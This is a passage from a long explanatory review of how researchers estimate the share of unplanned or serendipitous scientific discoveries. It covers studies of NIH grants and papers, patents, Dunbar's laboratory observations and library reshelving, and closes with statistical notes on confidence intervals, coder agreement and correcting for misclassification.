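Aslan and colleagues tested 11 versions of the program on the tenth of the grant records they had held back from training. They scored each abstract by the overlap between the program's categories and the NIH's, calculated in the same way as the Tanimoto score for drugs. The best version's median score was 0.80. The program may be less accurate on papers, because the test used only grant abstracts and scientists write papers for different readers.

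The final sample contained 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, and 1,251,826 grant-paper pairs. It excludes grants that led to no papers, so it cannot show how often planned research produced none.

Some of the NIH's categories are near duplicates, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". If a grant had one of these and its paper had the other, the paper would seem to have changed topic. The team therefore also merged the categories into 32 clusters, based on how often the NIH assigns them to the same grant.

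Each pair then gets two scores. The first records whether the paper has at least one category that its grant lacks, and the second is the share of the paper's categories that the grant lacks. Aslan and colleagues call these categories "unexpected", but "new" is more accurate, since nobody asked the investigators what they had expected.

Suppose a grant pays for a trial of a scheme to help people stop smoking, and the researchers plan to measure lung function. The NIH assigns the grant to tobacco, lung and prevention. The paper reports that lung function improved and that people who stopped also had fewer heart attacks, and the program assigns the paper to tobacco, tobacco smoke and health, lung, and heart disease. Two of the paper's four categories are new, so it scores yes, and its share of new categories is 50 per cent. Merging combines the two tobacco categories, which leaves the paper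 with three clusters, of which only heart disease is new. It still scores yes, but the share falls to 33 per cent.

If the paper had left out the heart attacks, it would score yes before merging, because of the extra tobacco category, and no after merging. Dropping the prevention category doesn't affect either score, since both measure only what a paper adds to its proposal. A team that abandoned half its plan and reported on the rest as promised would therefore score zero.

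### What share of papers had new topics

| Measure | All categories | After merging into 32 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one new category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, allowing for errors by the program | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that are new | 40% | 33% |
| The same, allowing for errors by the program | 35% | 30% |
| Papers with no category in common with their grant | 13% | 11% |

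Aslan and colleagues read these results as support for both sides of the old argument. Bush and Van Slyke could cite the 70 per cent of papers that went beyond the topics of their grant, and Kilgore could cite the 87 per cent that shared at least one topic with their grant.

The 70 per cent is the least informative of these figures, because the chance of at least one new category rises with the number of categories a paper has. If each category had only a one in five chance of being new, a paper with five would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one new category. Results also look more planned when the proposal is written broadly, as penicillin does when Fleming's goal is described broadly. With each additional category on the grant, the average share of new categories in its papers was about three percentage points lower.

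To allow for errors, the team estimated how often the program assigned each category wrongly and deleted new categories at that rate. They did not add categories that the program had missed, which biases the corrected figures downwards. However, the correction also treats errors as equally common among new and shared categories, which probably biases the figures upwards, because a category that the NIH had also given to the grant is more likely to be right. The fall from 40 to 35 per cent implies that roughly a fifth of the program's labels were wrong. If all of those were among the new categories, the average share would be about 26 per cent.

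The team also checked the method by hand. They picked 40 disease grants at random, with one paper from each, and shuffled the abstracts. Two experts then assigned each abstract to diseases in an international medical classification. Agreement between the experts was 0.68 for specific diseases and 0.89 for broad groups, and they settled their differences by discussion. The team dropped two pairs that the experts could not classify. The program had found a new disease category in 19 of the remaining 38 pairs, and the experts agreed in 18 of them. In the other 19 pairs, the experts found a new disease in four. The program and the experts therefore agreed on 33 of 38 pairs, or 87 per cent.

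This is good evidence that the program can tell when a paper moves to another disease. By the experts' classification, 22 of the 38 papers (58 per cent) did so, although with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 per cent. But the check did not cover categories such as genetics or prevention, which also count towards the 70 per cent. A paper can gain one of these categories because the researchers used a different technique on the disease they had planned to study.

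The figures are probably too high because the study compares each paper with one grant at a time, and many papers come from more than one grant. The sample has 1.25 million pairs of grants and papers but only 715,961 different papers. If a team with a grant on asthma and another with a grant on obesity write a joint paper about asthma in obese patients, the paper has a new category relative to each grant, even though both teams stayed with their subject.

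The treatment of long projects has the opposite effect. Aslan and colleagues combined each project's original application with its later renewals and revisions. They excluded any single record with more than 15 categories, but some combined projects have as many as 20, so they seem to have pooled the categories from different years. If researchers wrote an unplanned finding into a renewal application, it would then count as planned. A study would have to use only the first application to be sure of comparing results with what researchers originally intended.

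Merging the categories can hide real changes of topic and still leave false ones. The infectious disease cluster includes anthrax, malaria and cervical cancer, so a project could move between very different illnesses without appearing to change topic. Macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, is in the cluster for neurodegenerative diseases rather than the one for eye diseases, so a grant on eye disease that led to a paper on macular degeneration could still seem to have changed topic.

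### Targeted calls for research

The NIH sometimes announces a narrow topic, sets money aside for it and invites proposals. These requests for applications are the closest it comes to Kilgore's kind of planning, and the share of its grants awarded through them rose from 2 per cent in 1985 to over 25 per cent in 2015. If targeting keeps scientists on the subject, papers from these grants should have fewer new categories than papers from projects that scientists proposed on their own initiative.

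After Aslan and colleagues adjusted for the size and age of the grant, the institute that paid for it and several other differences, papers from targeted calls were about four percentage points more likely to have a new category, and their average share of new categories was about three to four points higher. The difference in the likelihood of having a new category shrank to about three points when they also adjusted for the type of grant.

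One possible explanation, from McKenna's review nine years earlier, is that some researchers may address their application to a particular disease because funding is available for it, then carry on with the work they already wanted to do. A targeted call would attract more of these applications than an open competition, and the resulting papers would cover topics missing from the application even if nothing unexpected happened in the laboratory. Aslan and colleagues do not test this. They point out that some calls come from pressure by Congress and patient groups, while others come from NIH managers who want to support unusual science that reviewers tend to reject. The study's data do not separate the two kinds of call.

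Bush's view that basic research brings more surprises has only weak support. Papers from disease-focused grants had an average share of new categories about three points lower than that of other papers, and for clinical research the difference was about one point. But clinical grants were slightly more likely to lead to papers with at least one new category.

These differences are much smaller than the one for centre grants, which support a group of researchers under one award. Papers from centre grants were about 12 points more likely to have a new category than papers from miscellaneous grants, the analysis's baseline. This probably has little to do with surprise, since one abstract can't list everything a centre will work on.

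Scientists chose whether to apply for targeted or open grants, so the comparison between them is not an experiment. It is still evidence against the claim that targeting suppresses spillovers.

### When a new topic is not a surprise

Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a category can be new to the text without being unexpected to the investigators or others in their field, and suggest using interviews and surveys to check. In the smoking example, the researchers might have planned to record heart attacks but left this out of a short abstract, or they might have added the category deliberately because a colleague who studied the heart had joined the team.

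A result can also be a surprise without changing the topic. Barry Marshall's bacteria grew only because of a long Easter weekend, but if he had applied for a grant to grow them, the paper would have matched the application. So would a paper on a trial in which a drug that was supposed to protect patients harmed them. Comparing topics helps answer only one of the four questions that can define an unplanned discovery, whether the target was unplanned, and it answers that one only roughly. Detecting an unexpected result would require comparing the hypothesis in the proposal with the finding in the paper.

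Most of the papers also don't report major discoveries. The team repeated the analysis on the papers among the 10, 5 and 1 per cent most cited for their year and subject, and the results changed by no more than 1.4 per cent. Highly cited papers were therefore about as likely to have new categories as ordinary ones. In Nagaoka's survey, though, American respondents reported serendipity somewhat more often for highly cited papers than for ordinary ones. Even the top 1 per cent is a far broader group than the discoveries on Krauss's or Schindler's lists, so the 70 per cent can't be compared directly with the shares from those lists.

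### Patents outside the funded disease

A result can stay within the planned topic and still prove useful for another disease. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked for such results in the patents of drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012, linking the patents to NIH grants through the scientific papers they cite.

Azoulay and colleagues also wanted to know how many patents the money had caused, since the NIH might favour fields that were already about to produce inventions. An NIH institute generally funds applications in order of their score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so a research area that happens to have more applications just above the cut-off receives extra money largely by luck. They used this extra money to estimate that another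 $10 million for a research area leads to about 2.7 more company patents related to its work.

They then counted patents by disease and found that the extra $10 million led to about 1.4 more patents in the funding institute's disease area and 2.2 more for other diseases. The team concluded that half of the patents resulting from NIH funding are for a different disease. These two estimates add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so they are not parts of that total, and both have wide margins of error. A simpler analysis that does not rely on the extra money gives 2.7 patents for the same disease and 2.3 for others. The share outside the funded disease is therefore 46 or 61 per cent, depending on the method, and "about half" is a fair summary.

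However, that half is not the share that was unplanned. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the National Cancer Institute paying for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which could also help people who work on ageing or on regrowing tissue. The scientists would have done what they proposed, and the funder may well have expected the work to have wide uses. A patent linked to the scientists' work could belong to a company that has never had contact with them. It need not cite their papers, because the main count includes patents that cite similar papers.

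Nearly half of the drugs traced in Sampat's draft led back to a grant in a different disease area, which agrees with the patent study. The drugs whose patents NIH researchers held themselves provide a closer test, because the path from grant to drug was shorter. Among those that came from a grant with a disease focus, only 23 per cent were first approved for a different disease. Part of the larger figure probably reflects the number of steps and people between a grant and a drug, rather than how often scientists leave their plans.

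### Surprise to readers

Other researchers use the text of papers to measure how much a finding surprises its readers. Shi and Evans (2023) analysed unusual combinations of subjects, and of the fields that papers draw on. Evans, with Petroff and King, later reported in *Advancing science by designing for surprise* (2026) that such combinations strongly predict whether a paper will be among the 10 per cent most cited, and that the most surprising papers are about five times as likely to become major hits.

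A project that went entirely to plan can still get a high score of this kind. Evans and colleagues find that the most influential surprises come from "knowledge expeditions", in which scientists from one field take on problems in a distant one. A physicist who applies for funding to work on a question in biology, and then answers it, could write a very surprising paper without departing from the proposal. By contrast, a team with a grant on a rare disease might publish a routine paper on diabetes, which would not surprise diabetes specialists but would fall into a category that the grant did not have.

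How surprising a result is also depends on the audience. Evans and colleagues imagine two students who write dissertations with the same experiments, data and findings. One presents the work to specialists who already expected the result, and the other to an audience with different assumptions, who learn much more from it. Both students' research was planned to the same extent, however much it surprised the audience.

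The two kinds of measure could still complement each other. Evans and colleagues criticise scientists who notice a surprising pattern in their data, invent a hypothesis to fit it, and write as if they had expected the pattern. A reader of the paper alone can't easily detect this, but someone with the original proposal could check whether it contained the hypothesis. Evans and colleagues also suggest that language models trained on a field's literature could estimate what its members expect. Such estimates might show whether a new topic or result surprised the field, which the NIH categories cannot show.

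Studies of novelty in grant proposals come closer to the comparison that Aslan and colleagues made, but they use a different reference point. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) covers hundreds of thousands of grants from the NIH and the US National Science Foundation, and reports that more novel proposals led to papers with more citations. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) covers 8,715 education projects and 84,519 papers by the researchers who led them. It defines a proposal's novelty as its distance in meaning from earlier proposals funded by the same division. A proposal can differ greatly from earlier ones and still produce exactly the results it promised. But the same kind of calculation could measure the distance between a proposal and its own papers, which would show how far each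 project had moved without first sorting everything into the NIH's categories.

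## Observing unexpected results in working laboratories

A grant application and the resulting papers show only the start and end of a project. They leave out failed experiments and results nobody could explain. Observers can capture these by recording scientists while they work, before anyone knows which results will matter.

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed unexpected results in working laboratories in the early 1990s. He counted the results of experiments, most of which never lead to a discovery, but writers often cite his work for the claim that 30 to 50 per cent of scientific discoveries are accidental.

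### A year in four laboratories

In his 1997 chapter *How scientists think*, Dunbar says he approached six leading molecular biologists at one American university and chose four of their laboratories. *In memoriam*, The Transmitter's obituary of Dunbar, places the work at Stanford. The laboratories had seven to 31 members, not counting the head, and studied either how organisms develop or the viruses, bacteria and parasites that cause disease.

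Dunbar spent the first four months getting to know the scientists. He noticed that many new ideas came up at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent work and the others question it, so he recorded these meetings. He also interviewed the presenter before each one about hypotheses and plans, and afterwards about what had changed. By the end of the year he had followed 19 projects.

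He chose projects that had just started or were about to, so he could not know which would succeed. In the largest laboratory, two of the four projects he followed led to discoveries, one failed, and one made little progress. One of the discoveries happened during a meeting he was taping. In another laboratory, a project led to two papers, but the researchers never reached their goal of finding out what a particular piece of a gene did. A list of major discoveries would leave out most of these projects.

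Dunbar's recordings also showed that scientists often could not remember the steps by which an idea had developed. They used 99 analogies in 16 of the meetings, but rarely remembered any when he interviewed them afterwards. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys like Nagaoka's, which rely on memory.

### How many results were unexpected

In *How Scientists Reason* (1994), Dunbar's student Lisa Baker analysed four meetings of the largest laboratory, which worked on immunology. The presenters reported 16 experiments with a total of 70 conditions. A condition is one version of an experiment, such as cells treated with a particular antibody, or untreated cells for comparison. Baker compared each result with the presenter's prediction, which she took mainly from the interviews and the talk itself. If the presenter had made no prediction, or she could not tell what it was, she coded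 the result as indeterminate.

Dunbar's chapter evidently covers the same four meetings, since it has the same 70 conditions and the same number of comments from colleagues, but its coding is different. A result counted as unexpected if the scientist had predicted something else or expressed surprise, and as exploratory if the scientist had made no prediction.

| | Baker | Dunbar |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 22 | 22 |
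| Unexpected | 27 | 18 |
| Exploratory or indeterminate | 21 | 30 |
| Unexpected, as a share of all 70 | 39% | 26% |
| Unexpected, as a share of results with a known prediction | 55% | 45% |

If the only difference is that nine results moved from "unexpected" to "exploratory", the two codings agree on 61 of 70 results. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.81, which most researchers would consider good. Even so, the share of results coded as unexpected fell by a third.

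Some of Dunbar's 18 unexpected results were only mild surprises. Eight were consistent with the scientist's hypothesis, for example because the predicted effect appeared but was much larger. The other ten, or 14 per cent of the 70, were of a different kind from what the scientist had predicted.

These four meetings are also not a representative sample of science. Dunbar and Baker picked this laboratory because it had produced many expected and unexpected findings. Only two scientists presented at the four meetings, and Baker chose one because he had made an important discovery at his second meeting. She chose the other, who made no major advance, for balance.

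### What the scientists did next

Dunbar and Baker were mainly interested in how scientists react to surprises. In psychology experiments, people often seem to look only for evidence that supports their hypothesis. In a well-known example, the experimenter says the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and volunteers try to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guess "even numbers going up by two", test it with sets like 8, 10, 12, and never find out that any three increasing numbers fit the rule.

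The immunologists discussed unexpected results more than expected ones. Baker counted 164 passages in which presenters reasoned about unexpected results, compared with 43 about expected ones. Colleagues commented 176 times on the unexpected results and 23 times on the expected ones. The scientists tried to work out the biology behind unexpected results in 161 passages and to explain them away in 18, for example by arguing that someone had done the experiment wrongly. They proposed 41 new hypotheses about unexpected results and none about expected ones.

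However, between four and ten of the 27 unexpected results received most of the discussion, and 13 led to no new hypothesis. According to Dunbar, scientists ignored a surprise early in a project if it contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They pursued it if it contradicted a central belief of their field, or if it came late in the project.

Colleagues also influenced what a presenter concluded. At one meeting of an HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions about how the virus works from five sets of findings. Colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of those conclusions.

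Dunbar's later descriptions were less flattering. In a talk reported by Times Higher Education, he said that scientists first look for a fault in the method and propose new experiments to get around it. They consider a new theory only when several unexpected results form a pattern, and he had never seen anyone suddenly propose a theory because of a single one. He was more critical in a Wired article, excerpted in Today on the Interwebs' *Accept Defeat* (2010). He said scientists sometimes spent a month on a project and then threw the data away because they made no sense. They might also drop an odd result that had come up several times. He acknowledged that nobody can pursue everything, but said people "often choose badly".

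These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Baker counted a new hypothesis whenever someone changed one part of a statement such as "these cells bind to brain tissue", which is a much smaller step than a new theory. Scientists may also have repeated an experiment and ruled out the obvious mistakes before they present its result, so they would already be partly done with blaming the method. If so, recordings of meetings also miss the failures that people discarded at the bench.

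### From unexpected results to accidental discoveries

Writers who say that 30 to 50 per cent of discoveries are accidental often cite a 2005 chapter by Dunbar and the psychologist Jonathan Fugelsang, which draws on this programme of laboratory observation. The figure is about right for unexpected results, which made up between 26 and 55 per cent of the results in the four immunology meetings, depending on the coding and on whether exploratory results are included. But a result is not necessarily a discovery, and an unexpected one need not involve an accident.

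Other accounts of Dunbar's work use different units. Times Higher Education and The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure* both reported that more than half of the *experiments* gave unexpected results. *Learning from our mistakes* (2010), in the student newspaper The Varsity, reported that over half of research *findings* were unexpected. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes the Wired article's figures, which are that more than half of the *data* were unexpected, and over 75 per cent in some laboratories. These units are not interchangeable, since in Baker's sample 39 per cent of conditions gave an unexpected result, but two-thirds of experiments had at least one condition that did. None of these percentages is a share of discoveries.

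Estimating how many discoveries began with an unexpected result requires knowing how often each kind of result leads to a discovery, as well as how many results are unexpected. Suppose 40 per cent of a laboratory's results are unexpected. If they are as likely as the others to lead to a discovery, 40 per cent of its discoveries will start from an unexpected result. If they are half as likely, perhaps because many are mistakes, the share is 25 per cent. If they are three times as likely, it is 67 per cent.

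Most discoveries also rest on many results. If a discovery draws on 20 independent results, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being unexpected, the chance that all 20 were expected is about 1 in 27,000. Classifying a discovery as unplanned if any of its results was unexpected would therefore make the unplanned share close to 100 per cent.

Dunbar could in principle have coded the discoveries themselves, because he had recordings from before, during and after some of them. But there were few, with only six projects leading to discoveries or breakthroughs in the largest laboratory and the one that studied parasites. If three of the six had been unplanned, the true share of unplanned discoveries could plausibly have been anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent.

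Dunbar did not think scientists owed their discoveries mainly to luck. In the talk, he said the idea that discoveries are accidental had some truth in it but was surrounded by a large myth. Scientists call a result unexpected, he said, "but it's a direct product of the way they have conducted the experiment". He thought they liked stories of luck partly because the stories suggest that someone in a small laboratory has as good a chance as someone in a rich one. The view attributed to him in the claim about accidental discoveries is therefore close to the one he was arguing against.

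### The chance that one scientist missed

Observing scientists at work can also reveal the chances they miss, which lists of discoveries leave out. In Barber and Fox's case of the floppy-eared rabbits, for example, Lewis Thomas found out why the ears had flopped and Aaron Kellner did not. *Revisiting the floppy-eared-rabbit serendipity circumstance* (Nguyen and Khuc, 2022) uses the two men as examples of serendipity gained and lost.

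Each of the methods described so far would record Thomas's observation and miss Kellner's. A list of discoveries would include Thomas's finding about cartilage and count one unplanned discovery out of one. Researchers surveying authors could ask Thomas about his paper, but Kellner had no such paper to ask about. Comparing proposals with publications would be even worse, because if Kellner published only what he had set out to study, his project would count as having gone to plan, although he had seen the same surprising thing as Thomas.

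An observer in both laboratories would have recorded two unexpected results, one of which led to a discovery. The case does not show that half of such observations lead to discoveries, because Barber and Fox wrote about it after Thomas had succeeded. If eight other scientists had seen floppy ears and told nobody, the rate would be one in ten.

Scientists can miss a discovery even when they are curious. Ross and colleagues read Barber and Fox as showing that the discovery depended on funding and time as well as on the surprising observation. Scientists can also misread a result. According to *Successful errors and other odd ways to new discoveries*, Zulzer had probably found the right way to extract insulin from the pancreas before Frederick Banting and Charles Best, who are credited with discovering it. But he gave his rabbits too much, and they died in convulsions. Too much insulin causes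 convulsions by lowering blood sugar, so the deaths were a sign that the extract worked.

### Rearranging the library shelves

Dunbar recorded surprises, but he could not add more to see whether scientists would discover more. A change in library rules came close to doing that, and Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) used it in *Serendipity in Science* as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

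In the 1970s, North American research libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title, except that they shelved journals with an organisation's name in the title under the organisation. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore among the As. A new cataloguing standard, which most libraries adopted in 1981, ended this exception and moved the journal to the Js. A doctor who went to fetch it would now walk past a different set of journals, which could be about any subject because the order was alphabetical.

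Nahm and colleagues examined about 2.4 million papers published from 1978 to 1997 by about 524,000 researchers at 115 universities. They compared researchers before and after the change, and universities that had already made the change with those that had not. Researchers who had used a journal that moved became less likely to cite its old neighbours and more likely to cite its new ones. After the change, they were one to five percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, compared with an average of 69 per cent. Their use of familiar journals stayed about the same.

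The extra exposure from the change in shelving had no detectable effect, on average, on how innovative the research was. Nahm and colleagues counted a paper as more innovative if later papers that cited it tended not to cite the older work it built on, which suggests that it changed the direction of its field.

It did seem to matter for some researchers. The study calls researchers "open" if they already cited a lot of work outside their main field. These researchers became about 8 per cent more likely to publish an innovative paper, relative to the least open. Researchers who had published mostly in one field did not gain. They became less likely to cite unfamiliar journals and more likely to cite familiar ones, possibly because the move made it harder to find things and they fell back on what they knew. Nahm and colleagues conclude that the "prepared mind" in Pasteur's remark is more an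 open mind than an experienced one.

An estimate like this helps show the effect of additional chance encounters, which the share of discoveries that were unplanned cannot. Even if half of all discoveries had begun with a chance encounter with an unfamiliar article, more encounters would not necessarily produce more discoveries, because scientists might already come across more unfamiliar work than they can use. The reshelving changed how much unfamiliar work scientists came across but not their skills or interests, so the change in their papers is evidence of what the extra encounters did. The sample also includes ordinary papers, so it does not depend on anyone having a good story to tell. However, the study does not show how many discoveries began in the library.

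The finding about open researchers is less secure than the one about citations. Nahm and colleagues could find the exact year of the change for only 49 of the 115 libraries, and assumed 1981 for the rest. About 88 per cent of the universities therefore count as having switched in the same year, which leaves few to compare them with. If something else in the 1980s favoured researchers who read widely, such as better ways of searching the literature, the team could have wrongly attributed its effect to the shelves. The results were similar when they used only universities that had switched in other years, which makes this explanation less likely, but that check relies on far fewer libraries. They also had no record of what anyone saw while browsing, and inferred it from the order of titles in the catalogue.

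## Why the estimates differ and what they can show

Campanario (1996) said in *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery* that writing about chance in science tended to be "anecdotal, hagiographic and rarely systematic". Researchers have now produced more than a dozen systematic counts, but their results range from 1.5 to 90 per cent.

One of the larger counts from working laboratories is in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), by Fugelsang, Dunbar and two colleagues. They analysed 12 meetings of three molecular biology laboratories and found that 223 of 417 results, or 53 per cent, were inconsistent with what the scientists had predicted.

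The table below compares these counts. The "question" column shows which of the four questions (unplanned target, accidental event, unexpected result or unforeseen use) most closely matches each study.

| Source | Unit | Sampling frame | Question | Who judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | Drug | 1,437 approved small molecules | Accident or use | Researchers, from four histories | 5.8% (24.1% with derivatives) |
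| López-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) | Drug | 20 newer antidepressants | Target or result | Researchers, from papers and company documents | At most 10% |
| *The roles of academia, rare diseases, and repurposing* | Drug or drug class | 26 transformative drugs | Use | Researchers, from drug histories | 35% |
| *Predictable serendipity* | Discovery | Over 750, all sciences | Accident | Krauss, from reported histories | About 17% |
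| Thagard | Discovery | 100 breakthroughs | Accident | Thagard | About 25% |
| Schindler | Discovery | 33 prize-winning discoveries of new things in nature | Result | Schindler, from Nobel documents | 58% |
| Ekers, cited by Norris | Discovery | 17 in astronomy | Target | Ekers | 59% |
| Norris | Discovery | Hubble's ten greatest | Target | Norris, from plans and the funding proposal | 50% (90% not key projects) |
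| Campanario | Paper | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | Accident | Authors, unprompted | 8.3% |
| McBirnie | Paper | About 5,000 such commentaries | Any, if the author wrote "serendipity" | Authors, unprompted | 1.5% |
| 2016 survey, cited by Ross and colleagues | Not known | Over 3,000 researchers | Not known | The researchers | 17% |
| Nagaoka and colleagues, United States | Paper | 1% most cited | Target | Authors, when asked | 49% |
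| Nagaoka and colleagues, Japan | Paper | 1% most cited | Target | Authors, when asked | 75% |
| Aslan and colleagues | Pair of grant and paper | 1.25 million NIH pairs | Target | Computer program | 70% (13% with no shared category) |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Patent | Company patents linked to NIH grants | Use | Researchers, by disease area | 46% or 61% |
| Baker | Laboratory result | 70 results, four meetings | Result | Observer | 39% (26% in Dunbar's coding) |
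| Fugelsang and colleagues | Laboratory result | 417 results, 12 meetings | Result | Observers | 53% |

Only the first eight rows count discoveries, if drugs are treated as discoveries. Most of the other rows give shares of papers, patents or laboratory results, few of which are major discoveries.

### Definition, sample and chance

Differences in definition produce the widest gaps. American researchers' answers about their highly cited papers imply an unplanned share of 7, 33, 49 or 86 per cent, depending on which answer is used to define "unplanned". All four figures describe the same papers, so neither the sample nor chance can explain the differences. Similarly, the unplanned share of Hubble's ten greatest discoveries is 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the definition of "planned".

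Readers easily lose track of the definition behind an estimate. In their NIH comparison, Aslan and colleagues looked for new topics and had no record of whether a finding surprised anyone. The Science Museum of Virginia's *Question Your World* (2025) nevertheless presented the comparison as a measure of "the prevalence and impact of unexpected findings".

The share of discoveries counted as unplanned also rises when researchers count more of the history as part of each discovery. Copeland retells the story of vitamin C, in which a former student of the scurvy researcher Charles King happened to end up in Albert Szent-Györgyi's laboratory in Hungary. This led to the tests showing that a chemical Szent-Györgyi had already isolated was the vitamin. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who wrote the history, found several such accidents and thought that none of them was the crucial one. In the history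 of penicillin, a mouldy cantaloupe that the laboratory assistant Mary Hunt picked up at a market led to a better way of producing the drug. Her find counts as an accident in the discovery only if the discovery extends past Fleming's plate to a medicine that doctors could use. Ross and colleagues warn that every discovery has some moment of surprise behind it, so without a cut-off in the codebook the share could come close to 100 per cent.

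Estimates vary with the sample even when the definition stays the same. Schindler's rule gives 58 per cent for discoveries of new things in nature, but 27 per cent for all the physics prizes, assuming the theories and instruments were planned. López-Muñoz and colleagues found a serendipitous step in seven of the ten Auckland drugs they also classified, but in only two of 20 newer antidepressants. That contrast overstates the change over time because the ten drugs come from a list of drugs with lucky histories.

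Chance matters most in the small samples. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. If p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, Wilson's formula for the interval is:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Campanario's 17 of 205, p is 0.083 and the formula becomes (0.083 + 0.009 ± 0.039) ÷ 1.019, which gives an interval of about 5 to 13 per cent.

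The same calculation gives 14 to 20 per cent for Krauss's list and 18 to 34 per cent for Thagard's, so chance could explain the gap between them. It could also explain the differences among the figures from Ekers (36 to 78 per cent), Schindler (41 to 73) and Norris (50 per cent, with a range of 24 to 76). But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Campanario's figure and Krauss's, and it can't explain why Schindler's is more than three times Krauss's.

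These intervals assume that the cases are independent and drawn at random from a larger group, which is rarely true. Krauss's list includes every Nobel Prize-winning discovery up to 2022, so that part of it is not a sample. The 417 laboratory results would have an interval of 49 to 58 per cent, but they come from only 28 projects in three laboratories. One wrong assumption can produce several unexpected results in the same project, so the real uncertainty is greater.

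### When coders disagree

Two people can apply the same definition to the same cases and still get different answers. The usual measure of coder agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two coders might classify 100 discoveries like this:

| | Second coder: unplanned | Second coder: planned |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: unplanned | 12 | 8 |
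| First coder: planned | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 cases. Each calls 20 per cent of the cases unplanned, so if they were guessing independently at that rate, they would agree on about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is much less impressive than 84 per cent.

Both coders would report that 20 per cent of the discoveries were unplanned, but they agree on only 12 of the 28 that at least one of them called unplanned. Matching totals are therefore poor evidence that a codebook is reliable.

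Coders can also agree well on individual results and still arrive at different shares. Baker's and Dunbar's codings of the immunology meetings have a kappa of about 0.81 across their three categories, and 0.71 when results are classed only as unexpected or not. But Dunbar's share of unexpected results is a third lower than Baker's, because the changes between the two codings all went in the same direction. Kappa also doesn't detect mistakes that the coders share, such as when both rely on a history that leaves out the accident.

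Aslan and colleagues followed a common convention and called agreement of 0.68 "substantial" and 0.89 "almost perfect". Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues report no agreement figure for their 84 drugs. This is a more serious gap because, of the ten drugs in both their study and that of López-Muñoz and colleagues, the two teams coded three differently.

### Errors that raise or lower the share

Unrecorded accidents lower the estimated share, and how much they lower it depends on which documents the coders read. Five of the 17 authors Campanario counted as lucky had explained or hinted at the accident in the original article. If Campanario had read only the articles, the count would have been five of 205, or 2.4 per cent instead of 8.3 per cent.

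The overlap between sources gives a rough estimate of how many drugs with a recorded accident the Auckland study missed. Of the study's 84 drugs, 72 appear in Sneader's history and 56 in at least one of the other three sources, with 44 in both. Sneader's history therefore includes 79 per cent of the drugs in the other sources. If it also includes 79 per cent of all drugs with a recorded accident, there are about 92 such drugs, eight more than the study found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

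The true number of recorded accidents is probably higher. The method assumes that a drug's presence in one source doesn't affect its chance of appearing in another, but famous drugs are more likely to appear in all of them. The estimate also leaves out accidents nobody wrote down. Even so, 92 drugs would be only 6.4 per cent of the total, so missing such stories makes far less difference than the decision to count derivatives.

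Fame affects which accidents get recorded. Nine drugs, including penicillin, cisplatin, lithium and imipramine, appear in all four sources and average seven derivatives each. The 28 drugs that appear only in Sneader average fewer than two. Writers seem to prefer stories about drugs that led to many derivatives, which makes the average accident look more consequential than it was. A good story can also help a discovery get onto a list of great ones, which raises the unplanned share of the list.

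Exaggerated stories also raise the estimated share of unplanned discoveries. According to Yaqub, Merton acknowledged that many anecdotes of serendipity were understated, exaggerated or apocryphal. Merton wrote reminders in the margins of his papers to check the anecdotes, but mostly couldn't determine whether they were accurate.

An unexpected laboratory result may be due to a mistake. Fugelsang and colleagues report that scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results. The scientists followed up 154 of the 223, and 84 recurred. If only unexpected results that recur should count, the unexpected share of all results falls from 53 per cent to between 20 per cent (if none of the 69 they did not follow up would have recurred) and 37 per cent (if all of them would have).

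People mostly tell accident stories that end well, and the share of important discoveries that were unplanned leaves out failed plans as well as failed accidents. These missing failures therefore matter mainly when someone uses the share to judge how productive accidents are.

### Correcting for coding errors

If researchers know how often their coding goes wrong, they can correct the share. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly unplanned discoveries that the coding identifies as unplanned, and specificity is the proportion of truly planned ones that it identifies as planned. The observed share combines the unplanned discoveries that the coding catches with the planned ones that it misclassifies:

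observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a study classifies 17 per cent of discoveries as unplanned. If its sensitivity is 0.6, because many accidents go unrecorded, and its specificity is 0.95, because a few stories of accidents are false, the true share is (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.55, or about 22 per cent.

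When most discoveries are planned, the estimated true share of accidents depends heavily on specificity, because even a low error rate among planned discoveries produces many false accidents. In the same example, the true share would be 27 per cent with a specificity of 0.99 and 14 per cent with a specificity of 0.90. The second figure is below the observed share even though the coding still misses four in ten real accidents. Checking whether famous accident stories are true can therefore matter as much as searching for forgotten accidents.

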